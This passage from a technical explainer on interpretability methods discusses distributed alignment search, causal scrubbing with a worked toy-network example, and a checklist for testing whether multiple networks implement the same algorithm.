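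Both extensions add nonlinear functions to DAS. The more complex one uses its extra layers only during training, so some of the gain may come from a better search rather than a more permissive map. The organisers still ask for more controls to check that such methods find variables in the model rather than learn them from the training signal.

The results for the carry show why a benchmark score isn't enough. *MIB* found results at chance for Gemma-2 and only faint signs of success for Llama, and predicted that improving on them would require real progress. A more flexible linear map from Sutter and colleagues later improved on them, but its success seems to have come from a parasite feature.

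In November 2026, Muratore and Mathis reported that their method performs on par with supervised alignment on the benchmark, without a prepared list of counterfactual answers. The researcher supplies the possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, and the method takes the expected answer from the model itself. It can therefore also learn from questions the model answers wrongly, which the benchmark excludes.

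### Testing the whole hypothesis at once

Swapping one variable at a time can miss errors that appear only in combination. Suppose a network stores its final answer in three copies and outputs the majority. Swapping any one copy doesn't change the output, so a hypothesis in which the copies play no role has an IIA of 100%. But if the researcher swaps two copies together, the network outputs the source's answer, and the same hypothesis has an IIA of only 50% on the same/different task.

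Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces as many activations as the hypothesis allows in a single run. Parts that should hold a variable under the hypothesis get activations from a random input with the same value of that variable, while parts that should be irrelevant get them from any random input. If the hypothesis is right, performance should not change.

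We can test the hypothesis that u holds B1 and v holds B2 on the input 0,0,1,1, where both pairs match and the answer is 1. We take u's value from 1,1,1,0, whose first pair matches, and v's value from 0,1,0,0, whose second pair matches. In network 1, u and v are both still 1, so the answer doesn't change. In network 4, u is 1 because a1 equals a3 in the first source input, but v is 0 because a2 differs from a4 in the second. The answer changes to 0, so the hypothesis fails for network 4. Across all such replacements, network 4 keeps its original answer only half the time.

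The method can also give one unit different values for different later units that take it as input. It does this by treating each path from input to output as if it had its own copy of the units along it. This produces combinations that ordinary swaps cannot, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

Causal scrubbing can miss problems that interchange interventions catch. It only makes replacements that should leave the answer unchanged, so it doesn't test whether changing B1 changes the answer as predicted. The hypothesis that every detail of the input matters allows no replacements, so it passes on every network. Researchers also usually compare average performance before and after scrubbing, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

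### A protocol for claims about many networks

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that a high score does not by itself justify a causal claim. They want papers to state whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if the assumptions failed. For alignment searches, one such assumption is that the optimisation finds real alignments and not artefacts. None of the ten papers they read closely had a section on these assumptions, and eight relied wholly or partly on a score instead. Lin and Liu chose these papers deliberately, so the figures don't show how common the problem is. Two independent coders also examined 30 papers, but mainly from titles and abstracts, which can't establish what the full texts leave out.

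For a claim that many networks implement the same algorithm, the checks in this section suggest a short protocol:

1. State the high-level model, the class of maps and the number of coordinates for each variable before running the search.
2. Repeat the search on networks with different seeds and architectures, and report every score. Let the variable's layer differ between networks. Success with five seeds of one architecture supports a claim about that architecture only.
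3. Run the same search for rival algorithms, a control task and an untrained network, and report the margins.
4. Hold out whole categories of input, such as the separate names that exposed the untrained Pythia model.
5. Delete the aligned site and report the kind of lesion and the change in accuracy, next to the change for random sites of the same size.

### When the checks disagree

A harmless deletion doesn't always count against an alignment, because the network may hold another copy of the variable, as network 2 does. Researchers who suspect copies can delete the candidate sites together and check whether the damage exceeds the sum of the separate effects.

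Failure on held-out inputs also has two possible explanations. The map may have memorised its training examples, or the network may use a different algorithm for the new inputs, as GPT-2 seemed to do when adding three numbers. The second explanation is more plausible if a simple property of the input, such as a statement's position in a list, predicts where the swaps fail.

Changing the class of maps can improve the result of one of the protocol's second and third steps while weakening the other. For the GRUs that counted items with a shared symbol, replacing rotations with linear maps made the one-counter score similar to those of the other recurrent networks, but cut its margin over the two-counter program from 12 points to 2. A researcher should therefore report the scores for both classes of maps.
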